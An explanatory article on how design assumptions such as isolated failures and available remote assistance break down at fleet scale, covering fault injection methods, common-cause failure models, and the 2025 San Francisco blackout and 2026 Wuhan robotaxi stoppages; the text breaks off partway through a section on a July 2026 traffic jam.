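# Design assumptions that fail at scale in autonomous systems, and how fault injection can test for them

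## What faults, fallbacks and fault injection are

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are the best-known example. Others include equipment that disconnects parts of a power grid on its own and software agents that work through long tasks on a computer. Designers have to make assumptions about the world around such a system, and some of those assumptions hold for a trial with a few dozen units but not for a fleet of thousands. Engineers can look for the weak points in advance by fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault and recording how the system responds.

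### One car at one dark signal

Four things have to go right for a driverless car to safely cross a junction where the traffic signal has lost power.

The car has to detect that the traffic signal is dark. Its cameras have to find the signal, and its software has to register that no lamp is lit. Low sun on a camera lens can make the car miss the signal and drive on as if the junction had none.

Next, the car has to interpret what it has detected. A traffic signal may be dark because of a blown fuse or because the whole district has lost power, and the two look identical from the stop line. A car that correctly detects the dark signal can still fail by treating a district-wide power cut as a local defect.

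The car must then decide what to do. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. Asking is sensible when staff are available to answer, but if all of them are busy, waiting for an answer is a bad decision, even if the car has read the situation correctly.

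The remaining faults are in action. The car may correctly decide to take its turn but then creep forward so hesitantly that the cross traffic never yields.

*Failure Semantics* (Wanjari, 2026) presents these stages as layers of a design, with a further layer for feedback and learning. The interpretation layer determines how severe and urgent a condition is, how far it extends and what response it requires. The scheme is one researcher's proposal, and Wanjari concedes that no prototype or controlled experiment supports it yet. It is still useful for locating the point where a response went wrong, partly because the stages differ from the way engineers divide the software. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical self-driving program as separate units for perception, route planning, driving decisions and motion control. None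 of those units is explicitly assigned interpretation, so a team that tests each one against its own requirements could miss a gap in interpretation.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although everyday speech uses "fault" for almost anything that goes wrong. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event, observable from outside the system, in which the service it delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge the cause to be.

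A cracked solder joint in one of the car's cameras is a fault. If the damaged image leads the software to store "green" for a red signal, the stored value is an error. If the car then enters the junction on red, it has failed. A fault does not always lead to a failure. The crack may open only in cold weather and lie dormant until winter, the software may use a correct reading from a second camera instead, or the car may turn onto another road before it reaches the signal.

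Faults can also start outside the car. When one system fails, its failure becomes an external fault for any system that depended on it. For example, if a transformer burns out and the electricity supply fails, the lost supply is a fault for the traffic signal. The signal goes dark, which is a fault for the car, and if the car stalls, that is a fault for the bus behind it. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can harm a system only if the system already contains an internal fault that makes the harm possible, which they call a vulnerability. A dark signal therefore stalls a car only if something in the car's design turns the dark signal into a long wait.

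### What happens when the car cannot continue

Designers choose an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, rather than trying to build a car for every road and every kind of weather. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules that the state's motor vehicle department adopted in April 2026, gives environmental conditions, time of day, and traffic and road characteristics as examples. The examples do not include how many other cars in the same fleet need help at that moment, though the wording would not rule that out.

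A trip can end early because the car leaves its domain or part of the driving system breaks down. The response to either is called the fallback. Who performs it depends on the level of automation, as defined in ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), better known in the industry as SAE J3016. A Level 3 system relies on a human who is ready to take over, while a Level 4 system, the kind in a robotaxi, performs the fallback itself.

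The fallback should bring the car to a minimal risk condition. California DMV defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car should stop, but the location matters. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school (Stanford CIS, 2022) considers a car to have plainly reached a minimal risk condition if it is stopped on a wide shoulder, out of traffic, with its flashers on. A car stopped in an active travel lane is harder to classify. If its driveshaft has snapped in heavy traffic, it may be unable to reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane is the best it can do. That reason does not justify stopping in the lane if the driveshaft still works.

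A robotaxi can request remote assistance before abandoning a trip. Autonomous vehicles generally stop and request it when the right action is unclear, according to Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2025). Under the California rules, a remote assistant is a person who gives the car information or advice so that it can continue, and who may also give it a new goal or tell it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Remote assistants do not drive the car, unlike remote drivers, who brake, steer and accelerate in real time from another location.

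Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a trade magazine, illustrates the difference between remote driving and remote assistance with a car that needs help to complete a passing manoeuvre. In remote driving, someone in the operations centre takes over with a joystick and the car's cameras. In remote assistance, the same person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. The magazine's example treats the remotely driven car as Level 3 and the remotely assisted car as Level 4, so the distinction affects how much automation a company can claim.

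BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. A late answer from the human should therefore never cause a collision, because the car does not depend on the answer to avoid one. The car does need the answer to get moving, so for a single car on a quiet street, a slow reply makes the passenger late.

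### Assumptions made at design time

That last judgement depends on several things being true of the street and the operations centre. A design-time assumption is something the designers took to be true of the world or the operation, and on which the safety of the design depends. It may appear in a requirements document, or it may never have been written down. Three such assumptions matter when the signal is dark.

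One design assumption is that failures are isolated. For example, if the signal at this junction is out, the next one works and the other cars in the fleet are driving normally. Engineers have long made assumptions like this. A designer who fits two identical computers so that one can take over from the other assumes that they will not fail together. Avižienis and colleagues list violations of this independence assumption among the basic ways in which protection against faults falls short. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one shared cause makes several units fail together, such as a power cut that darkens every signal in a district.

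Another assumption is that human help is available. Waymo set up its confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they worked during smaller outages. The same checks were in place during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, but requests spiked and some cars waited too long for replies. Wanjari names two assumptions that failed: that failures would be isolated and that there would be enough human capacity to respond.

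The remaining assumption is that stopping is safe, which is not always true. The 2004 taxonomy defines a fail-halt system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. For a washing machine, the two are much the same. A car that halts in a travel lane is fail-halt, but whether it is also fail-safe depends on whether the road behind it is empty or has, for example, a fire engine on it.

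These assumptions depend on each other. Waiting in the lane is tolerable because the wait is short, and the wait is short because few cars are in trouble at once, which leaves an assistant free to help. If many cars fail at the same time, the other two assumptions can fail too.

### Broken parts and inadequate specifications

A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown in a part that was sound when it left the factory. For example, a memory chip might corrupt a value, or a camera might fail. Engineers can't predict when a particular camera will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate across many cameras, install spares and add circuits that detect the loss.

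The car that waits at a dark signal for an overloaded operations centre may have no such fault. Its cameras and radio link work and its software follows the specification, but the specification is inadequate. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by judging failure against the system's purpose rather than its specification. If a service complies with its specification but is unacceptable to its users, the fault is in the specification, and they list "unwarranted assumptions" as one form such a fault can take. They add that people may recognise this kind of failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may then disagree about whether it was a failure at all.

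The road vehicle standard ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware faults. It grades risks from A (lowest) to D by severity, exposure and controllability. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system has failed. Concas and colleagues consider the two complementary and recommend that designers of self-driving vehicles use both. In 2020 they also criticised both standards for being written with human-supervised vehicles in mind, but ISO 21448 then existed only in a preliminary version, so the criticism may not apply to its final text.

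California DMV requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The argument must cover functional safety and the safety of the intended function, and the DMV lists operational safety separately. A shortage of remote assistants probably belongs under operational safety, since it is a staffing problem that inspecting a vehicle would not reveal.

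### The four parts of a fault injection experiment

Waiting for rare faults to occur naturally is a slow way to learn how a system handles them. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) proposed physically injecting faults into a prototype to validate a computer's protective mechanisms. In a later paper, *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) described such experiments in terms of four sets, known by their initials as FARM.

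F is the set of faults to inject. A, for activation, is the workload, meaning what the system is doing while the fault is present. R is the set of readouts that the testers record during each run. M is the set of measures that they compute afterwards from F, A and R. For the car, F might contain a signal that goes dark, A the route and the surrounding traffic, and R the times at which the car registers the dark signal, sends a request and clears the junction. M might be the share of runs in which the car clears the junction within a minute.

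Testers need to choose the workload as carefully as the fault. If the simulated route never passes the dark signal, the fault stays dormant and the run doesn't show how the car copes with it. Arlat and colleagues exclude such runs when they evaluate how well a system handles errors. They sort the rest by true-or-false statements, such as whether the system signalled an error and whether it still delivered proper service. Someone has to define proper service beforehand. Testers looking for design faults usually use the specification as their reference, so a car that follows a bad specification will pass.

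The central measure is coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault properly within a given time. Testers estimate it by

C(t) = N(t) / n

where n is the number of runs and N(t) the number in which the desired response has occurred by time t. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a team simulates 500 approaches to a dark signal and watches each for 60 seconds, and that the car is across in 470 of them. The estimate of C(60) is 0.94. In the other 30 runs the car might have crossed after 70 seconds, or it might have stood there all night; the readouts stop too early to tell. As an estimate of how often the car gets across eventually, 0.94 therefore errs on the low side.

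Experiments like this expose defects in the protective mechanisms, which engineers can then repair, and supply numbers for predicting how dependable the system will be in service. For the predictions to be unbiased, Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the workloads at random from those that the testers expect in real operation. But those expectations can contain the same assumptions as the design. If the team expects one dark signal at a time and an assistant who is always free, its figure of 0.94 holds only for those conditions, and not for an evening when two hundred signals are dark and every car in the fleet is calling the same ten people.

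## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic signals went dark over a wide area, and Waymo's robotaxis began to stop at junctions and in traffic lanes.

The fullest account is Waymo's filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry paying passengers (Waymo, 2026). The commission had asked how many cars stopped, for how long and why. The city's response two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), draws on the records of emergency dispatchers, firefighters and transit staff. Waymo was arguing against new rules and the city was arguing for them,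 so both had reason to choose facts that helped their case. The times they report are still consistent enough to reconstruct the day.

### From noon to the next afternoon

Some traffic signals were already dark at noon. According to Waymo, for the first few hours its cars had no notable trouble with them and kept carrying passengers.

The city's records contain at least one early exception. Dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation at 2:18 pm. The first unit arrived two minutes later and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to leave their normal duties to move the car so that other units could get in.

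At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to their depot because its own facilities had lost power, not because of the traffic signals. At 4 pm, its press team told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars were still serving the city and that the company was monitoring the situation (*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*, Mass Transit, 2026).

At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Remote assistants took longer than usual to answer, and some cars waited at dark traffic signals until they got an answer.

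Within the next hour, Waymo cars blocked crews responding to two emergencies. At 5:14 pm dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, at 5:32, dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and messaged the robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the area. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car across Grant Avenue blocked another. A dispatcher called the hotline about it at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same fire.

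Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or bring them back. The suspension stopped new trips but left cars on the streets, and the city received most of its reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm. At 8:24 Mawakana texted the mayor that all the locations were clear and had been since before 7, but added that Waymo's teams were still finding new locations. Service resumed on Sunday, except in areas still without power.

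The hotline was a second bottleneck. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. City supervisors questioned Waymo about the delays at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told them that the surge in assistance requests had also slowed the hotline. The same surge had left the cars stuck. Dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

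Waymo and the city disagree about when the fleet's problems began. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the March hearing that they started "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. The car at the substation and the first hotline calls, at around 3 pm, support her account, but they are also consistent with Waymo's claim of a sharp rise at 5 pm. Most likely, scattered stoppages in the afternoon became widespread at dusk.

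### What each figure counts

Several numbers from that day circulate as if they measured the same thing.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo | Cars that spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm |
| More than 7,000 | Waymo | Dark signals that its cars crossed on the Saturday |
| 1,593 | Waymo | Stops of 120 seconds or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm |
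| 42 | SFMTA | Separate incidents at known locations, from reports to the city between 2 pm and midnight |
| At least 63 | SFCTA | Occasions when someone had to retrieve a car manually |

SFCTA's figure of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" almost certainly counts stops rather than cars. It cannot be a count of cars, because only 829 entered the area, and Waymo had about 1,000 in all of San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson also told The Voice of San Francisco that slightly more than 800 cars had entered the area. This implies that some cars stopped more than once, with an average of just under two stops per car.

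The count of 1,593 stops uses the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help, for example from a remote assistant. Waymo objects that not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Some may reflect erratic human drivers, a congested merge or a car waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and Waymo adds that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. The objection is fair but limited, because the stationary vehicle in front may have been another Waymo waiting for an answer at a dark signal, in which case the signal indirectly delayed the car behind it too.

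In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. This percentage doesn't show how long the cars were stopped, since a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop count the same. By Waymo's figures, at most 63 stops in that area and during those hours ended with someone retrieving the car, whereas SFCTA gives 63 as the minimum number of retrievals. Retrievals elsewhere or after 11 pm would add to the total. Waymo also points out that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the flow of traffic.

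The 7,000 crossings support Waymo's claim that its cars usually coped. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals and ended in crossings, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have followed a wait of two minutes or more. But the 7,000 crossings cover the whole day, including both the early afternoon, when assistants answered promptly, and the hours after 5 pm, when they did not.

The city's 42 incidents are far fewer than Waymo's 1,593 stops because the city could count only reported incidents with a location, and it merged repeated calls about the same incident. It had counted six the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the 42 involved more than one autonomous vehicle, and in seven cases a stationary Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, one of them for 41 minutes. SFMTA considers its count far too low because staff in an emergency put responding ahead of recording incidents.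 Counts of the cars that first responders moved themselves may also be too low. Waymo knows of two, while the city documented at least four.

None of these figures separates the harm done by the stranded robotaxis from the effects of the power cut, and SFMTA concedes that this is hard to do. The city received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, but the large majority had nothing to do with autonomous vehicles.

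### Why the cars asked before crossing

When a Waymo car reaches a dark traffic signal and requests confirmation, it waits there until a remote assistant handles the request. In CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the transcript of a session on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer Jack Stoddard describes the rule as having a "bias" towards asking for confirmation.

That bias was reasonable during Waymo's early deployment, when the fleet was small, because an unnecessary request delayed the passenger by a few seconds, while a car that misjudged a dark junction and drove on might have hit someone.

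The rule also worked in smaller outages, because few cars met a dark signal and those that did met only one or two. The number of requests depends on the number of cars multiplied by the number of dark signals each one meets. Suppose, for illustration, that a car sends a request at one dark signal in ten. Twenty cars that each meet two dark signals then send four requests. On 20 December the 829 cars made more than 7,000 crossings, or over eight each, which at the same rate would produce more than 700 requests. The assistants would receive well over a hundred times as many requests as in the small outage, even if the cars were no more likely to send one at any given junction.

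Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that the difficulty grew as the outage continued into the evening. The company also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. An operator that expects power back within the hour has little reason to change its fleet's rules.

Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote that it was refining the confirmation rule "to match our current scale", implying that the rule had suited a smaller operation. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they need confirmation less often. Jain told the hearing that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

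William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar point in the Chronicle's report, saying the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to act without the extra check. Whether removing the check is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a mistake, and Waymo's filing does not give the number of times assistants told a car to stay where it was. If they almost always approved the crossing, the check mostly added delay, but if they regularly refused, dropping it in a blackout removes a protection when junctions are most chaotic.

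### Rival diagnoses

Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure," saying the company could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems.

Waymo's own account largely supports the first part. The cars recognised the dark signals, sent their requests and waited, as their designers intended. But the waiting rule is part of the design, so the cars' software worked correctly only in the sense that it followed its specification. A larger staff would have hidden the weakness in the rule for longer without removing it.

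Koopman's criticism of the timing of the suspension is strong but incomplete. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said at the hearing that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely. An earlier suspension would have prevented new trips, but the cars already out would still have had to cross dark junctions or find somewhere to park. To make much difference, Waymo would have had to suspend service in the early afternoon, when by its own account nothing was going wrong.

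Waymo took both approaches in November 2026. It paused service in San Francisco after several of its cars caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, it announced a pause ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). The second pause is the kind of early withdrawal that Koopman recommended, although a substation fire, unlike a storm, comes without a forecast.

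In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. If one car cannot move until the car ahead has moved, it doesn't help for an assistant to answer the rear car first. Someone has to release the cars in the right order, which Smith suggests is difficult for a company that treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Smith also suspects that companies manage their queues of requests badly, which could make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would explain.

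Smith wrote within days of the event and labelled these explanations speculation. He also suggested that the power cut had taken down wireless communications. That now looks unlikely as the main cause, because Waymo describes a backlog of requests, which could form only if requests were getting through. Individual cars may still have lost their connection. Smith's point about independence has held up better. It also addresses a problem that Koopman's does not, because hiring more assistants would not help any of them decide which car to release first.

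Waymo calls the blackout a "novel challenge". In its filing, it told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking, arguing that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and that it had already identified improvements. Its representatives were more contrite at the hearing, where Cooper took full responsibility for the communication gaps and said that "we did not perform well", as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

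Waymo's claim of novelty is the weakest part of its case. Large power cuts are a known hazard in a city that has spent years planning for an earthquake, even if no robotaxi fleet of that size may have met a blackout of that size before. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law, had also foreseen the shortage of help and called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. In a paper he co-wrote in October 2025, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Wansley urged regulators to check before an emergency whether robotaxi companies could meet their obligations.

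The city asked the CPUC to work with the state's motor vehicle department to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test those plans with local agencies. The commission has so far acted on other matters. On 14 August 2026, its staff approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's larger service area and a new vehicle (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Three weeks later, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a first set of rules in *Track 1A Decision* (2026). It covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports and new vehicle types, among other subjects, but the proposed order contains nothing on mass stoppages. The proceeding remains open.

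### What Waymo has not disclosed

At first Waymo would not disclose the number of stops. At the January session Stoddard argued that the number was a trade secret because anyone who combined it with a map of the dark signals could work out how heavily the company uses its fleet. The judge, Robert Mason, asked whether the number alone was confidential, and Stoddard said it was. Waymo released the figure three weeks later but still claimed confidentiality for the similar data in its quarterly reports.

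The city still does not know how long most of the obstructions lasted. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say at the March hearing. The city has its own records of the duration of a few cases, such as the ambulance and the transit vehicle, but it cannot see the detailed reports that Waymo files with the CPUC. It therefore cannot check how many of the 1,593 stops lasted thirty minutes rather than three, or how many were near a fire station.

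Waymo has also not published how many remote assistants were on duty that evening. The nearest figure is in its post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026), which reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, but it is an average across all of Waymo's cities two months after the blackout, and not every vehicle is on the road at once. At the hearing, Waymo would not give the ratio of assistants to its total operating fleet or say when it would have more capacity.

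Demand for remote assistance is as unclear as supply. Waymo's filing describes requests at 5 pm as markedly above normal and replies as slower than typical, but gives no number for either. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office into seven developers of autonomous vehicles in early 2026, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether two or even ten times as many assistants would have kept the cars moving on 20 December.

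## Why failures stop being isolated

The number of remote assistants a fleet needs depends on how many cars may call at once. If cars get into trouble independently, that number is easy to predict, and it gets easier as the fleet grows. But the average number of calls is a poor guide to the peak if a single event can cause trouble for many cars together.

Two failures are independent if learning of one does not change the probability of the other. Tyre punctures on different robotaxis are independent in this sense. But when one robotaxi is waiting at a dark traffic signal, others are more likely to be doing the same, because whatever knocked out that signal has probably knocked out nearby ones too.

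### Forty calls at once

Take an invented fleet of 800 cars. In any five-minute window each car needs help with probability 0.01, so the operations centre can expect about eight calls. Suppose that it can handle up to 39 and that 40 would overwhelm it. If the cars fail independently, the number of calls K follows the binomial distribution:

P(K ≥ 40) = sum over k from 40 to 800 of C(800, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(800 − k)

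Here C(800, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cars call. The sum is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A centre operating around the clock would see such a window roughly once in 27 billion years, so a designer who trusted the calculation would feel free to ignore the possibility.

A shared event, such as a power cut, might also occur with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per window. While it lasts, each car needs help with probability 0.2, so the centre can expect 160 calls, and 40 or more are practically certain. The overall probability of 40 or more calls is therefore almost exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of the event. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so the centre would be overwhelmed about once every five weeks.

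Averaged over all windows, the shared event raises a single car's chance of needing help only from 0.01 to about 0.01002. An operator that tracks calls per car or per thousand miles would see no change, even though the probability of being overwhelmed has grown by a factor of hundreds of billions. If every car needed help twice as often, but still independently, the increase would be far smaller, with the chance of 40 or more calls reaching only about 1 in 4 million.

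A trial with 20 cars would hide the problem too, since the same power cut would produce only about four calls.

Reliability engineers call this kind of calculation a binomial failure rate model, in which shocks arrive at random and each unit then fails with a fixed probability. The model is still too simple for a city, since cars near the fire or under the same radio mast are more likely to fail together than cars across town. An operator with a few years of experience knows least about the two numbers that matter most, how often shocks arrive and how many cars each one stops.

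### Surroundings, software and communications

Cars in a fleet can all need help at once because of their shared surroundings, even when nothing is wrong with any of them. Cars in one city encounter the same weather, traffic signals and crowds. Waymo named the large number of disabled traffic lights as a main contributor to the gridlock during the San Francisco blackout.

Shared software also links failures, though less visibly. Human drivers respond to a dark traffic signal in different ways, so they rarely all make the same mistake. But if a fleet of cars runs the same program, and the program contains a rule that works badly in some situation, every car that meets that situation will apply the rule. An update can also carry a new defect to the whole fleet overnight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's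 estimate, including computers at otherwise unrelated airlines, hospitals and banks.

Communications and cloud services link cars that may be far apart. A robotaxi drives itself, but it depends on a mobile network and on the company's servers for bookings and remote assistance. If a server fails, two cars on opposite sides of a city can lose contact with the company at the same time.

These causes often combine, as they did in the blackout, when dark signals met a confirmation rule that every car shared.

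### Why a spare is worth less than it seems

Nuclear engineers met the same problem on a smaller scale, with pairs of pumps and pairs of control circuits. A designer installs two of these channels so that one can do the work if the other fails. If each channel fails when needed with probability q, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability q², or one in a million for q = 0.001.

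The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, splits q into two parts. A fraction β of a channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. Each channel then fails on its own with probability (1 − β)q, and a shared cause disables the pair with probability βq. Adding the two ways of losing both channels gives

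P(both fail) = (1 − β)²q² + βq

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the term for separate failures is about 0.9 in a million and the term for shared causes is 50 in a million. The total is about 51 times the estimate that assumes independent failures, although only one failure in twenty has a shared cause.

By the same formula, money spent on a third identical channel would be largely wasted. The estimate that assumes independent failures would fall to one in a billion, but the probability that a shared cause disables all three would still be 50 in a million. To lower the risk substantially, the designer has to reduce β, for instance by putting the channels in separate rooms or buying them from different manufacturers.

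Engineers estimate β from operating records, as the share of failures in which the other channel also failed from the same cause. When they have too few records, they use checklists. For example, the checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electronic control systems, gives points for measures such as physically separating the channels and building them with different technologies, then converts the score into a β between 0.5% and 10%.

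Neither method gives a firm number. If investigators examine 40 failures of a channel and find a shared cause in two, their estimate is 0.05, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.17. Under the formula, those limits mean the true risk could be anywhere from about 7 to about 170 times the independent estimate. The investigators also have to judge what counts as shared. If two valves stick a week apart after the same technician greased them badly, they might record one common-cause failure or two unrelated ones. Records from other sites add data, but using them means assuming that those sites have the same maintenance habits and weak points.

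The model also treats a shared cause as disabling every unit. That is reasonable for two pumps in one room, but in a fleet a shared cause usually stops only some of the cars, as it did in Wuhan.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Apollo Go had about 1,000 cars in the city (Smy, 2026), so roughly a tenth of them stopped.

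TechNode reported that some of the cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went from car to car to get passengers out and tow the vehicles away, finishing in the early hours of 1 April. The police reported no injuries.

In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. Lu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The trip took almost two hours instead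 of the usual 20 minutes.

The emergency line was probably overloaded or working intermittently rather than dead, since passengers had different experiences with the button. TechNode reported that the buttons failed. Lu's car did pull off the main carriageway, but only after the SOS system had responded. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes another passenger, who saw an on-screen message promising staff within five minutes, waited ten, pressed the button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent also blamed the network. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a third passenger pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and got through to customer service only after more than 20 calls.

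The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a phrase that could cover many causes, from a server fault to a software update. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking a hundred days since the outage, states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered a minimal-risk stop.

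The passengers' accounts partly support Zhu's view. Two of them heard about a network problem from the company's systems or staff, and Lu's car could evidently still steer and drive, since it later moved off the carriageway. But a customer service agent may know only what is in a script during an outage. It is also unclear why a failed cloud platform would stop only a tenth of the fleet. Many cars may have been parked, or the failure may have hit one group of servers or one mobile operator. A defect in one version of the software would fit the numbers equally well.

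No official explanation seems to have followed. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of an investigation. In September FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a business article of 27 November, also gives no cause, but reports that the service was testing on roads in one Wuhan district to prepare for a phased commercial return. In August Apollo Go revised its user agreement, which now lists network faults, interrupted communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a ride. The revised agreement shows that the company now regards a lost connection as foreseeable, but not that one caused the March outage.

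Apollo Go had already suspended service in August 2024 because of a fault in its maps, according to FintecDaily. Map data is also a shared dependency, since every car that loads a faulty map has the same fault.

The Wuhan failure and the San Francisco blackout offer different engineering lessons, although commentators often compare them and Fortune (2026) calls the blackout probably the closest parallel. In San Francisco, everyone could see the dark signals, and an operator could in principle have withdrawn its cars from the affected streets. In Wuhan, nobody reported any disturbance outside the fleet. If Zhu is right, the operator also lost some of its ability to command the cars just when it needed to move them.

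### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

San Francisco's next mass stoppage came on 4 July 2026, when people driving home from the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge jammed the roads of the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in the traffic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and that the jam also trapped city shuttle buses.

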